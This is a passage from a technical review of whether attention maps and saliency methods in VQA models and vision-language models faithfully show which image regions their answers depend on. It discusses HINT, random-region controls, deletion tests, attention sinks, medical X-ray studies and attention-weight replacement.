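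1. Each detected box gets a human score, E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the box. With averages of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.
2. The box also gets a network score, the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features, summed over those features. It measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the box.
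3. HINT finds every pair of boxes that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, and penalises the network by the difference between its two scores. The ordinary loss for wrong answers stays in place.

Human maps were available for about 6% of the data. Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP and from 62.85% to 63.38% on VQA 2.0.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the same ranking penalty to the attention weights instead of the gradients. The maps became more like the human ones, but accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve, at 39.37%. They attribute this to the layers after attention, which can still ignore the visual content. The result seriously weakens human-like attention as evidence of grounding, because a network can be trained to produce more human-like maps without relying less on the answer prior. Matching human maps is also no longer an independent test once a network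 has been trained to match them.

The scores by answer type complicate the comparison between the two methods:

| Network on VQA-CP | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 |
| Trained on attention weights | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 |
| Trained on gradients (HINT) | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 |

Nearly all of HINT's lead over training the attention weights comes from yes/no questions. Teney and colleagues later showed that a program could score over 80% on such questions without using the image. On questions with other answers, training the attention weights gained 2.0 points and HINT gained 2.9.

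Selvaraju and colleagues had a more direct argument for preferring gradients. They hid one region at a time and recorded how much the network's score for its answer changed. The resulting ranking of regions correlated at 0.10 with attention and 0.48 with the gradients. In their experiment, attention was a poor guide to what the answer depended on, even though the network had only one attention step.

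People nevertheless trusted the attention maps more after HINT training. In a comparison using 100 images with questions, 31% of respondents found the HINT-trained network more trustworthy and 16.5% preferred the base network. The respondents had no way to see whether the answers depended on the highlighted regions, so a plausible map could have gained their trust without being faithful.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed a problem that HINT doesn't address. When asked "What is the man eating?", the base network wrongly answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, even though the region that most influenced this answer was the banana he was eating.

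Their method first picks a few boxes that probably matter and makes the correct answer more sensitive to one of them. It then penalises the network if wrong answers ranked above the correct one, up to five of them, are more sensitive to that box than the correct answer is. In the example, the banana should affect the score for "banana" more than the score for "hot dog".

This brought accuracy on VQA-CP to 49.5% with boxes based on people's written explanations, and to 49.1% with boxes based on the unblurring maps. When Wu and Mooney chose the boxes using only the nouns in the question and answer, accuracy was still 48.5%. So human evidence added at most one point, which should have raised some doubt about where the rest of the gain came from.

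### The random-region control

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with deliberately wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the network had to rely on whatever people had considered irrelevant. In two others they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The results are averages of five runs:

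| Regions used in training | HINT, all | HINT, other | Self-critical, all | Self-critical, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 46.9 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 45.1 |

The base network scored 40.1% overall and 47.2% on the questions with other answers, so every version gained eight or nine points overall, regardless of what it learned to rely on. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant, and the versions mostly got the same questions right and wrong.

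Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra penalty stopped the network from fitting its training data so closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. "No" was the more common answer to yes/no questions in training and "yes" was more common in the test, so a network with a weaker bias towards "no" would score higher on the test. They checked this explanation with a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% accuracy on the test.

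On VQA 2.0, where forgetting the priors doesn't help, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, even when given the correct regions. The small improvement that Selvaraju and colleagues reported appeared only when fine-tuning also included examples without human maps.

The control shows that a higher VQA-CP score does not imply better grounding, but it does not show that training on human evidence is useless. HINT slightly shifted the network's sensitivity toward the human scores. Their rank correlation was 0.102 with human maps, compared with 0.011 for the base network and 0.051 to 0.057 with random regions. Training on human regions also gave higher accuracy than training on wrong ones for questions in the "other" answer category, by 1.6 to 2.9 points with self-critical reasoning. This difference is obscured in overall accuracy, the only measure tested for significance.

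More importantly, the experiment could not show whether a well-grounded network would be more robust, because none of the networks was well grounded. Even after HINT training with the correct regions, the most influential region was outside the three that people ranked highest for 70% of the correct answers. The figure for self-critical reasoning was 80%. A correlation of 0.102 indicates a weak treatment, so the lack of an accuracy gain is little evidence of what a strong treatment would do.

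The control also leaves alone the finding that attention agreed poorly with the effect of hiding regions, since that comparison didn't involve VQA-CP accuracy.

### Measuring grounding through the answers

All these correlations compare human marks with scores taken from inside the network, so they are only as reliable as those scores. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, use the network's answers instead. They ask the network each question three times, once with all the detected objects, once with only the relevant ones, and once with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

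For the question about what the woman left of the door is holding, the relevant objects are the woman, the door and the cup. A network passes if it answers "cup" when it receives all the objects, "cup" when it receives only those three, and something else when it receives only the floor and the lamp. A network that ignores the image fails because it gives the same answer all three times. The first answer doesn't have to be correct, so a network can also pass if it answers "glass" instead of "cup" the first two times.

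Reich and colleagues applied the test to Anderson and colleagues' network on GQA, a dataset that marks the relevant objects for most of its questions. They then compared the marked objects with three rankings of objects by importance, each produced by a different method. The match is high when the marked objects rank highest.

| How objects are ranked | Match on well-grounded answers | Match on other answers |
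|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 60.9% | 26.6% |
| Leaving out one object at a time | 29.8% | 16.0% |
| Gradients | 10.4% | 8.5% |

The map agreed with the marks much more often when the answer depended on the marked objects, so it carried some information about grounding. Reich and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Ying and colleagues, in which the most faithful importance measures for this network on GQA were attention and leaving out objects. Selvaraju and colleagues had found attention much worse than gradients for the same design on other data. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, and they suggest that one can't settle once and for all how faithful a network's attention maps are.

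On well-grounded answers, attention still matched the marked evidence about twice as well as leaving out objects did, so attention may make the network's reasons look more human than they are. Part of this gap could come from overlapping boxes. If two boxes cover the same woman, leaving out either one changes little, so leaving out objects one at a time underrates both.

Gradients hardly distinguished the two groups of answers. Selvaraju et al. and Shrestha et al. both measured grounding with gradients, so their low figures may be partly due to a poor measure. Reich et al. also report evidence that better grounding, by their measure, goes with higher accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. The idea behind HINT may therefore be right, even though HINT's gain on VQA-CP was bad evidence for it.

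### Attention on the evidence and a wrong answer

Researchers have often compared attention in present-day VLMs with the correctness of the answer. They hope that good maps go with correct answers, so that users could tell from the map when to trust the model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. In the early layers, most attention went to the text. Across several families of models, the deeper layers gave the marked evidence more weight than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

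How well attention maps match the marked evidence depends heavily on the layer. The researchers scored maps by AUROC, the probability that a random evidence patch gets more weight than a random other patch, where 50% is chance. Averaging all layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave 57.0%, only slightly better than chance. Their method averages only the best tenth of the layers, chosen with about a hundred labelled examples, and it reached 79.1%. For the 7B version, the figures were 68.5% and 85.2%. Averaging over layers can hide the informative ones, just as averaging over heads can.

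A model can give a wrong answer in two ways even when its attention map highlights the right evidence. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model connects "logitech" with "nano receiver", and they suspect that the two often appeared together in its training text. The answer probably came from that learned association rather than from the highlighted evidence. A model might also misread the total on a receipt as 16.80 instead of 18.60. In that case the map is faithful, because the answer does depend on the highlighted digits. Attention on the evidence is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

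Liu and colleagues then used the maps to alter the image. After removing isolated bright patches and smoothing the result, they multiplied every pixel by

0.5 + 0.5 · e

where e is the value of the map at that pixel. The brightest regions keep their original brightness and regions with no attention become half as bright. The model then answers from the altered image, without any retraining. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs.

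| Model | Source of the map | Original image | Highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3 | 82.9 |

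All eight models improved, by an average of 5.67 points. But extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 caused memory problems, so half the models, including the one with the largest gain in the table, received highlights from Qwen2.5-VL. Gains in this half show that the highlighted regions were useful, but not that the models had attended to those regions themselves and then failed to use them.

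The Qwen and Gemma results are better evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Those models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points from highlights made with attention from their own family, so the maps marked information that the models had not fully used in their first answers. This makes it hard to read a map as the reason for an answer. Still, highlighting removed only about a tenth to a fifth of the errors, net of any new ones. The remaining errors must have other causes or need a stronger remedy.

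The main comparisons are with other ways to choose the region and with prompts that tell the model to use the image. Given the HINT results, the obvious further control is to highlight random regions of the same size. Random highlights are unlikely to match these gains, because dimming the evidence would presumably hurt on tasks that require reading small text. But the comparison would show how much the location contributes.

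### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, seem at first to contradict this picture of attention that finds the evidence. They tested whether a sharply focused map predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens to get one map, and described its shape with two numbers. One was the entropy,

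H = -Σ m_s log m_s

where m_s is patch s's share of the weight on the image. Entropy is low when a few patches have most of the weight. For the other number, they kept only the most strongly attended patches and counted the separate clusters.

Across 3,090 cases, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of clusters (95% confidence interval -0.034 to 0.036) and -0.012 with entropy. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same study with the same figures, so it doesn't count as a replication.

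Neither number depends on *where* the attention is. Suppose an image consists of four patches in a row, and the bus covers the first two:

| Map | Bus, front | Bus, back | Road | Sky | Weight on the bus | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

Maps A and B are equally sharp, but one highlights the bus and the other the sky. Map C is less sharp than either and puts the most weight on the bus. Liu and colleagues measured something like the weight on the bus, and Mann and colleagues measured the quantity in the last column. Attention can fall on the evidence even when its sharpness doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

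The correlation of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that attention to the *right* region is unrelated to correctness, although the second paper presents it as evidence against such a link. Testing this would require marking the evidence for each question and comparing the attention weight on it between correct and wrong answers.

Pooling the cases, about a third of which were counting questions, may also have hidden some relationships. A good map for "how many dogs are there?" may need several clusters, whereas one is enough for "is there a dog?", so more clusters could be a good sign for the first question and a bad sign for the second. Separate results for each model suggest that pooling isn't the whole explanation, since the best set of attention features explained under 1% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and 8% for PaliGemma.

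Attention contained some information about correctness. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance, but a simple classifier on the hidden state of a single layer reached 0.956. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, which also made it a much better predictor than the shape of the attention map.

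These comparisons do not establish whether the maps are faithful. A model that reads receipts badly could depend on the highlighted digits every time and still be wrong half the time, so a faithful map would look the same for its correct and incorrect answers. Mann and colleagues found that masking the most strongly attended patches lowered accuracy, even though the sharpness of the map did not predict whether an answer was correct.

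## Removing the image regions that attention highlights

Masking the most attended patches, as Mann and colleagues did, is a form of deletion test. It checks whether an answer depends on the regions that a map highlights. The simplest version has five steps:

1. The model answers a question about the full image.
2. The map ranks the regions of the image.
3. The researcher hides the highest-ranked regions, for example by painting them grey.
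4. The model answers the same question from the altered image.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 with random regions covering the same area.

Suppose 19 of 100 answers change when the regions highlighted by the map are removed, and 8 change when randomly chosen regions are removed. The difference of 11 answers is then due to the location of the highlighted regions. Without the random comparison in step 5, the 19 would be hard to interpret, because removing part of any image changes some answers.

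*AnswerMap* uses this version on an 8-by-8 grid of cells. It hides the eight highest-scoring cells, or 12.5% of the image, and counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the cells were hidden.

Other studies hide the image gradually and record how the model's confidence falls. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, measuring the probability the model assigns to its original response after 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels are removed. It also runs an insertion test, which adds the same pixels to a blank canvas. On captions, its own map beat the best of six other maps, which included raw attention and rollout, by 5.5% with 5% of the pixels hidden, but only by 2.6% with 30% hidden. Differences between maps may therefore be easier to see when little of the image is missing.

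### What replaces a hidden region

*A matter of attitude* (2023), a paper on maps for image classifiers, points out that a pixel can't be deleted, only replaced with another value, which brings its own bias. Blacking out a bus barely changes the image if the bus is black, but changes it a lot if the bus is white. Blurring a bus makes its number unreadable but leaves its colour visible, so it works as a mask for questions about the number but not for questions about the colour.

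A mask can also add false evidence. A grey patch on a chest X-ray may look like an opacity, a pale area that can be a sign of disease. A photograph with grey squares is also unlike most of a model's training data, so the answer may change because the image is unusual.

The random control removes part of this problem, but its regions have to match the map's in shape as well as area. Eight grey cells in one block can cover a whole object, whereas eight scattered cells leave most of every object visible. A map with one compact bright area could outperform scattered random cells partly because of its shape. Moving the map's block to another part of the image would be a fairer control.

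On yes/no questions, a model that guesses after losing all its evidence will still repeat its first answer about half the time, so removing the regions highlighted by even a perfect map may change only half the answers.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

Suppose a bus shows its route number, 42, on the front and on the side, and the question is "What number is the bus?"

| What the model can see | Answer |
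|---|---|
| Both signs | 42 |
| Front sign only | 42 |
| Side sign only | 42 |
| Neither sign | A guess |

The model can answer from either sign alone. If a map gives the front sign a weight of 0.7 and the side sign 0.2, hiding only its top region leaves the answer unchanged. The same is true of a map that peaks on the sky. The test distinguishes the two maps only when the researcher hides the top two regions of each, because this removes both signs in the first map. Whether a map passes can therefore depend on how much of the image the researcher hides.

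The question "Is the cup left of the plate?" has the opposite structure. The model needs to see both objects, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Hiding one object at a time works well here, while showing one at a time would make both look useless. Deletion and insertion tests therefore complement each other, but neither can confirm that the model used the spatial relation, because "Are there a cup and a plate?" also needs both objects and would give the same results. Only an intervention such as swapping the objects' positions would separate the two questions.

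When image regions are redundant, the deletion test also can't show which one the model used. The model may have used the front sign, and would have used the side sign only if the front one were missing. A map that highlights the front sign would then be faithful, but the test would count it as a failure.

Text can also make the image redundant. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) consider a model whose confidence stays at 1 however much of the image is hidden, because the question alone suggests the answer. Since deletion and insertion scores average the model's confidence over all amounts of hiding, every map gets a score of 1 on both, which is the worst possible score for deletion and the best possible for insertion. In their example, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?", and hiding the box a person drew around the racket barely lowers the model's confidence.

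The human box correctly shows where the racket is, but a model that still answers "yes" without the racket may never have used it. They are therefore too generous in treating the box as a perfect explanation that the test wrongly penalises. A flat curve could mean either that the image was redundant or that the model didn't use it.

*AnswerMap* reduces this ambiguity by also removing the whole image. With Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, hiding the regions chosen by its own map changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image. It also changed 22.0% of the answers that had stayed the same without the image, while hiding random regions changed 2.4% of them.

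The 22.0% is possible because a partial picture can mislead a model that would answer correctly with no picture at all. If the bus number is hidden, the model may read a house number instead, whereas with no picture it might correctly guess 42. Whether a region is necessary therefore depends on what else remains visible.

### Attention in the AnswerMap comparison

*AnswerMap* proposes a map built from the model's answers instead of its attention. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model each band alone and asks whether the thing in the query is there. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column, so a cell with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72.

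An older method, occlusion, greys out one cell at a time and records the effect on the answer. This is nearly a deletion test, so its result roughly shows how well a good ranking can do. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers that changed when regions were masked in grey.

| How the hidden cells were chosen | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
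| Row and column bands (the proposed map) | 53.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Random cells outside all the maps' regions | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

On GQA, whose questions are about objects and relations, attention did no better than chance. It scored 1.5 points below random, but that is at most 12 of 800 questions, too few to show that attention does worse. Gradient-weighted relevance, which combines attention with the answer's gradient, picked cells that mattered about four times as often as randomly chosen cells did. The network therefore contained information about which regions were useful that raw attention didn't show.

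The TextVQA results are less negative than the paper's summary, which says attention fails the test. Hiding the cells that attention highlights changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random cells, though attention's gain over random cells was only about a quarter of the best map's. Masking with blur instead of grey changed no TextVQA figure by more than 1.3 points, but both masks make small text unreadable, so we learn little from this check about questions on colour or shape.

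All the methods did worse on GQA than on TextVQA, probably partly because the visual evidence in GQA is more redundant. The material of a table, for example, is visible all over it, while a word on a sign usually appears in one place.

The deletion test also works on wrong answers, as Jacovi and Goldberg say any measure of faithfulness should. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, hiding the region highlighted by the proposed map overturned 69.5% of the model's false "yes" answers and 41.0% of its correct ones. Hiding random regions overturned 11.2% and 1.4%, respectively. So even when the object is absent, a "yes" often depends on some part of the image.

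These results come from the developers of the winning map, who had a reason to look for its strengths. They also tested three other models, but published deletion results for those models only for their own map, occlusion and random cells. Their map beat occlusion there by less than one point. The paper's deletion evidence against attention therefore comes from one model with four billion parameters.

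### Whether the map agrees with the model's own pointing

In the second test in *AnswerMap*, the model has to point at the object described in a phrase, and the test measures whether the map is bright there. The score is the probability that the cell the model points to is brighter in the map than a random cell, so 0.5 is chance.

On 800 descriptions from the RefCOCOg dataset, the proposed map scored 0.82, gradient-weighted relevance 0.66 and occlusion 0.65. Attention scored 0.38 in its best layer and 0.46 in its last. But on Qwen3-VL-8B, attention in the best layer reached 0.63, so attention does not always fail this test, even within one family of models.

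The "best" layer also scores worse than the last layer here. The developers chose one layer per model by comparing the maps of every layer with the model's points on 200 examples. For the 4B model they chose layer 15, presumably because its weighted centre follows the model's point better than the last layer's does, with a correlation of 0.22 instead of -0.04. They didn't use the deletion test to choose the layer, so another layer might have scored better on it.

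Testing whether a model can point to the right object is a weaker test of faithfulness than deleting image regions. A model can point correctly at a bus and still answer "red" based on learned associations with buses rather than the color in the image. The pointing test also suits the proposed map especially well, because asking whether an object is in a band of the image is close to asking where the object is.

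### Bright edges and sinks

Attention often goes to parts of the picture that contain little of interest. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) tested four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,800 image-question pairs and found that attention was disproportionately concentrated along the image border. It averaged each head's attention over the generated tokens, then divided the share of visual attention that a group of patches received by the share of the image they covered. For example, if the patches along the edge cover 20% of the image and get 40% of the visual attention, their ratio is 2.

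In an 8 by 8 grid, 28 of the 64 cells touch the border. If a map has bright edges, many of its eight selected cells will be there, where the main subject of a photograph rarely appears. *AnswerMap* attributes the poor pointing scores to attention sinks, and both explanations may apply to the same patches.

Cleaning the map could therefore help. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), a study of ten VLMs from four families, reports that the most attended image token in its cleaned map is often on the object in the question. Deleting the regions that such a map highlights would be a fairer test of the attention that remains. *AnswerMap* selected heads separately for each example and did no better than random, but it did not use the calibration examples that Kang and colleagues used to find their three good heads.

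So the comparison is strong evidence against the easiest map to draw, which uses one layer and leaves the attention sinks in, but weaker evidence against VLM attention maps in general.

### Attention on chest X-rays

A misleading attention map could do real harm in medical imaging. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested several medical VLMs and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about chest X-rays. For the medical model MedGemma-4B, they hid each of 256 image patches in turn and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. They ranked the patches by this drop and compared the ranking with the attention from the last text token, averaged over heads and layers 10 to 20.

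The rank correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was -0.098 for the basic version of MedGemma and -0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation for MedGemma was +0.061. The sign differed between the two sets, but in both, attention was almost useless for identifying the patches that affect the answer.

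LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a correlation of +0.137. It gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so the image had hardly any effect on its answers for attention to match.

Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 19.8% of the attention fell inside these boxes, but only 3.1% of the effect of hiding patches came from patches there, so a doctor looking at the map would think the model relied on the findings more than it did. In MedGemma, the boxes contained 8.7% of the attention and accounted for 14.8% of the effect, so its map made the model seem to rely on the findings less than it did.

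Redundancy in the image may weaken all these correlations. An enlarged heart, for example, covers many patches, so hiding one leaves its outline visible. Sadanandan and Behzadan include two ordinary X-ray classifiers to check that their protocol can detect good maps, and both classifiers' maps match the radiologists' markings better than shuffled maps do. But they don't report how well the classifiers' maps correlate with the effect of hiding single patches, the test where attention did worst, so we don't know how high a good map would score on it.

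The choice of mask doesn't seem to explain the result, since none of the fills they tried produced a positive correlation. They also tested CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays, by hiding either the radiologist's whole box or a random region of the same size. On one dataset, with a grey fill, hiding the box lowered the model's margin by 0.57 more than hiding the random region. With blur the difference was 0.69, so the effect didn't come from grey patches that look like disease. On the other dataset there was no clear difference. This comparison doesn't use attention maps, and it shows that a model can depend on the correct region in one dataset but not in another.

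### Important tokens away from the object

Another way to find the parts that matter is to damage the whole image and repair one token. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, did this inside the vision encoders of VLMs and of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. They ran each model on the normal image, then on a corrupted one, and then on the corrupted one with a single token's state copied from the normal run. The share of the loss that this copy repairs is

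Γ = (patched score - corrupted score) / (normal score - corrupted score)

If the normal score is 0.30, the corrupted score 0.20 and the patched score 0.27, Γ is 0.7, meaning patching the token recovered 70% of the lost score.

In 100 cases with CLIP, the correlation between Γ and a patch's overlap with the object's box was 0.062. In six larger models, it ranged from -0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the method of corrupting the image. Tokens that strongly affect the score can thus lie away from the object the text names.

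The overlap measure exaggerates the mismatch, though. It divides the area the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch that lies entirely within a box twenty times its size therefore scores only 0.05. One of the paper's examples of a mismatch is a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, which is about what a patch inside such a box would score. Other influential tokens had no overlap, so the finding doesn't depend on this example. But the study is preliminary, and one of the models had only one run.

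It also doesn't measure attention. It is relevant because a token's position in the grid may be a poor guide to its content once the encoder has mixed the patches. A map that highlights the background could then faithfully show which tokens the model used and still mislead anyone who assumes it shows the relevant objects.

### Evidence that attended regions matter

Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points for PaliGemma-3B, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. If the models' accuracies before masking equaled their overall accuracies of 67.6% and 78.6%, they lost at least 12% and 14% of their correct answers, respectively.

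These drops are relative to complete images. Hiding a random 30% of the image would also cause part of the loss, so only the remainder can be attributed to the attention map. In the TextVQA comparison, hiding a random eighth of the image changed 8.2% of correct answers. Masking pixels can't establish Mann and colleagues' conclusion that attention is causally necessary for extracting features, because it makes the removed content unavailable to every later part of the model, including the parts that don't involve attention.

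Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, also report a positive result for decoder attention. They sum the attention from an answer token to the visual tokens over all heads and layers and map the result back onto the vision encoder's grid. They report that a deletion metric validates these maps on charts and other data visualisations. Charts have much blank space and concentrate their information in a few marks and labels, so choosing regions better than chance should be easier on a chart than on a photograph.

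Liu and colleagues ran something close to an insertion test. They dimmed the less attended parts of the image, and accuracy rose. This result does not show whether the attended regions were necessary for the models' original answers.

### A test that hides words as well

Ky and colleagues propose a measure for questions where the text could replace the image. They use each method to rank both the image patches and the words of the prompt, then hide the top patches, the top words, or both. With f for the model's confidence, the deletion half of their measure is

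synergy = f(both hidden) - f(patches hidden) - f(words hidden) + f(nothing hidden)

Suppose the confidence is 0.9 with nothing hidden, 0.5 with the patches hidden, 0.4 with the words hidden and 0.3 with both hidden. The synergy is 0.3 - 0.5 - 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.3. Hiding the patches lowers the confidence by 0.4 when the words are visible but by only 0.1 when they are hidden, so the patches mattered mainly in combination with the words. If the model uses only the words, hiding the patches doesn't change the confidence and the synergy is zero.

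Ky and colleagues compared eight methods and a random ranking on three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. AttnLRP, which passes the answer's score backwards through the network, had the highest average, 0.102. Rollout averaged 0.101, and rollout weighted by gradients 0.099. Two methods designed for VLMs averaged 0.081, and the random ranking averaged 0.073. They conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful.

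The differences are statistically reliable but small, and the best method beat random by only 0.029. The eight methods didn't include raw attention, so the result supports corrected versions of attention but not the ordinary heat map.

The measure also does not solve the redundancy problem that motivated it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 with the image, the words, or both, and 0.1 with neither. A ranking that correctly finds all the evidence then gets a synergy of 0.1 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.9 = -0.8, while one that picks irrelevant patches and words gets zero. High scores therefore indicate regions that the model combines with the question, but low scores remain hard to interpret.

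### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the results that have an answer rate or an accuracy figure. The first two rows give the share of correct answers that changed, and the others give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and map | Task | Map's regions hidden | Random regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, one decoder layer | TextVQA | 18.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, one decoder layer | GQA | 3.0% | 4.5% |
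| LLaVA-1.5-7B, decoder attention | Not specified for this result | 8.2 points | No figure |
| PaliGemma-3B, decoder attention | Not specified for this result | 11.3 points | No figure |

The first two rows use the same model, layer and mask, so the difference must come from the questions and images. Attention beat random regions where the evidence is usually a small piece of text, but not where the questions are about objects and relations. The other two rows have no random control and hide 30% of the patches instead of 12.5% of the image, so they don't show whether attention was a better guide in LLaVA-1.5 or PaliGemma than in Qwen3-VL.

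Training could matter as well. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) add a separate grounding module to a VLM. After the model writes out something to check, a small set of learned vectors takes in that text, attends to the image features, and returns a visual summary for the model's next step. They first trained the module's output to match the meaning of the correct answer. Later they rewarded the whole system for correct answers, with a bonus when the module's attention agreed with a map from another vision-language model. Attention in a VLM's decoder is not normally trained to fall on the right regions, so a deletion test of one kind of attention map is little evidence about the other.

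How well rollout performs depends heavily on the test. It was barely better than random cells on TextVQA but came second of eight methods in the synergy comparison. The two studies used different models. The synergy measure also ranks words, so a method can do well on it without choosing the best patches for a plain deletion test.

The type of question may matter even within one task. According to *AnswerMap*, a 2026 paper by Song and colleagues, "Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous", found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input. Often, no attended region is necessary on its own. This variation would explain why the same kind of map passes one deletion test and fails another, if the tests contain different mixtures of questions.

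Such a finding still has two possible causes. The attended regions may be like the two signs on the bus, where each can stand in for the other, or the model may not use them at all. Hiding them all together, and then showing only them, would separate the cases:

| Case | Hide one attended region | Hide all attended regions | Show only the attended regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended regions can replace each other | Answer stays | Answer changes | Answer stays |
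| Model relies on other regions | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Model relies on the question alone | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays |

An average over a whole benchmark mixes these cases. If only a fifth of the questions have a region that the model can't do without, hiding the one region per image that a perfect map highlights will change no more than about 20% of the answers. A map that finds the right region only one time in five could reach the same figure on questions that all have such a region. A random control can't distinguish these two maps. Distinguishing them requires an estimate of the highest possible score on the same questions. For Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA, that maximum is at least 53.4%, the score of the best map.

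## Replacing attention weights and switching off attention heads

Researchers can change a model's attention directly instead of hiding part of the picture. They can overwrite a head's attention weights, stop the head from attending to the image, or force it to attend to one region, and then check whether the answer changes. The results seem contradictory at first. In one study, VLMs kept their accuracy when noise replaced many of their attention weights, but in another, switching off 20 heads left VLMs almost unable to locate an object.

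### Noise in place of learned weights

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* overwrites the attention in chosen decoder layers and heads with a pattern that it computes once per input and reuses everywhere. It tries three patterns:

- **Encoder attention.** This is the map from the last layer of the vision encoder, averaged over blocks of patches to fit the decoder's visual tokens.
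- **Patch complexity.** Each patch gets a value for how much its brightness varies and how strong its edges are, so gravel gets a high value and clear sky a low one.
- **Gaussian noise.** These are random numbers with no connection to the image.

None of the patterns depends on the question. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.54% with noise on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, compared with 65.75% with its own attention weights. The table shows accuracy with and without noise on this and three other benchmarks.

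| Model and layers changed | RealWorldQA | POPE | MathVista | VMCBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1 to 27 | 65.75 → 66.54 | 86.54 → 87.51 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 74.34 → 74.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 18 to 23 | 47.71 → 47.58 | 74.38 → 75.02 | 21.9 → 22.9 | 48.71 → 50.70 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 21 to 27 | 56.73 → 59.09 | 86.21 → 87.28 | 63.7 → 64.3 | 66.79 → 67.80 |

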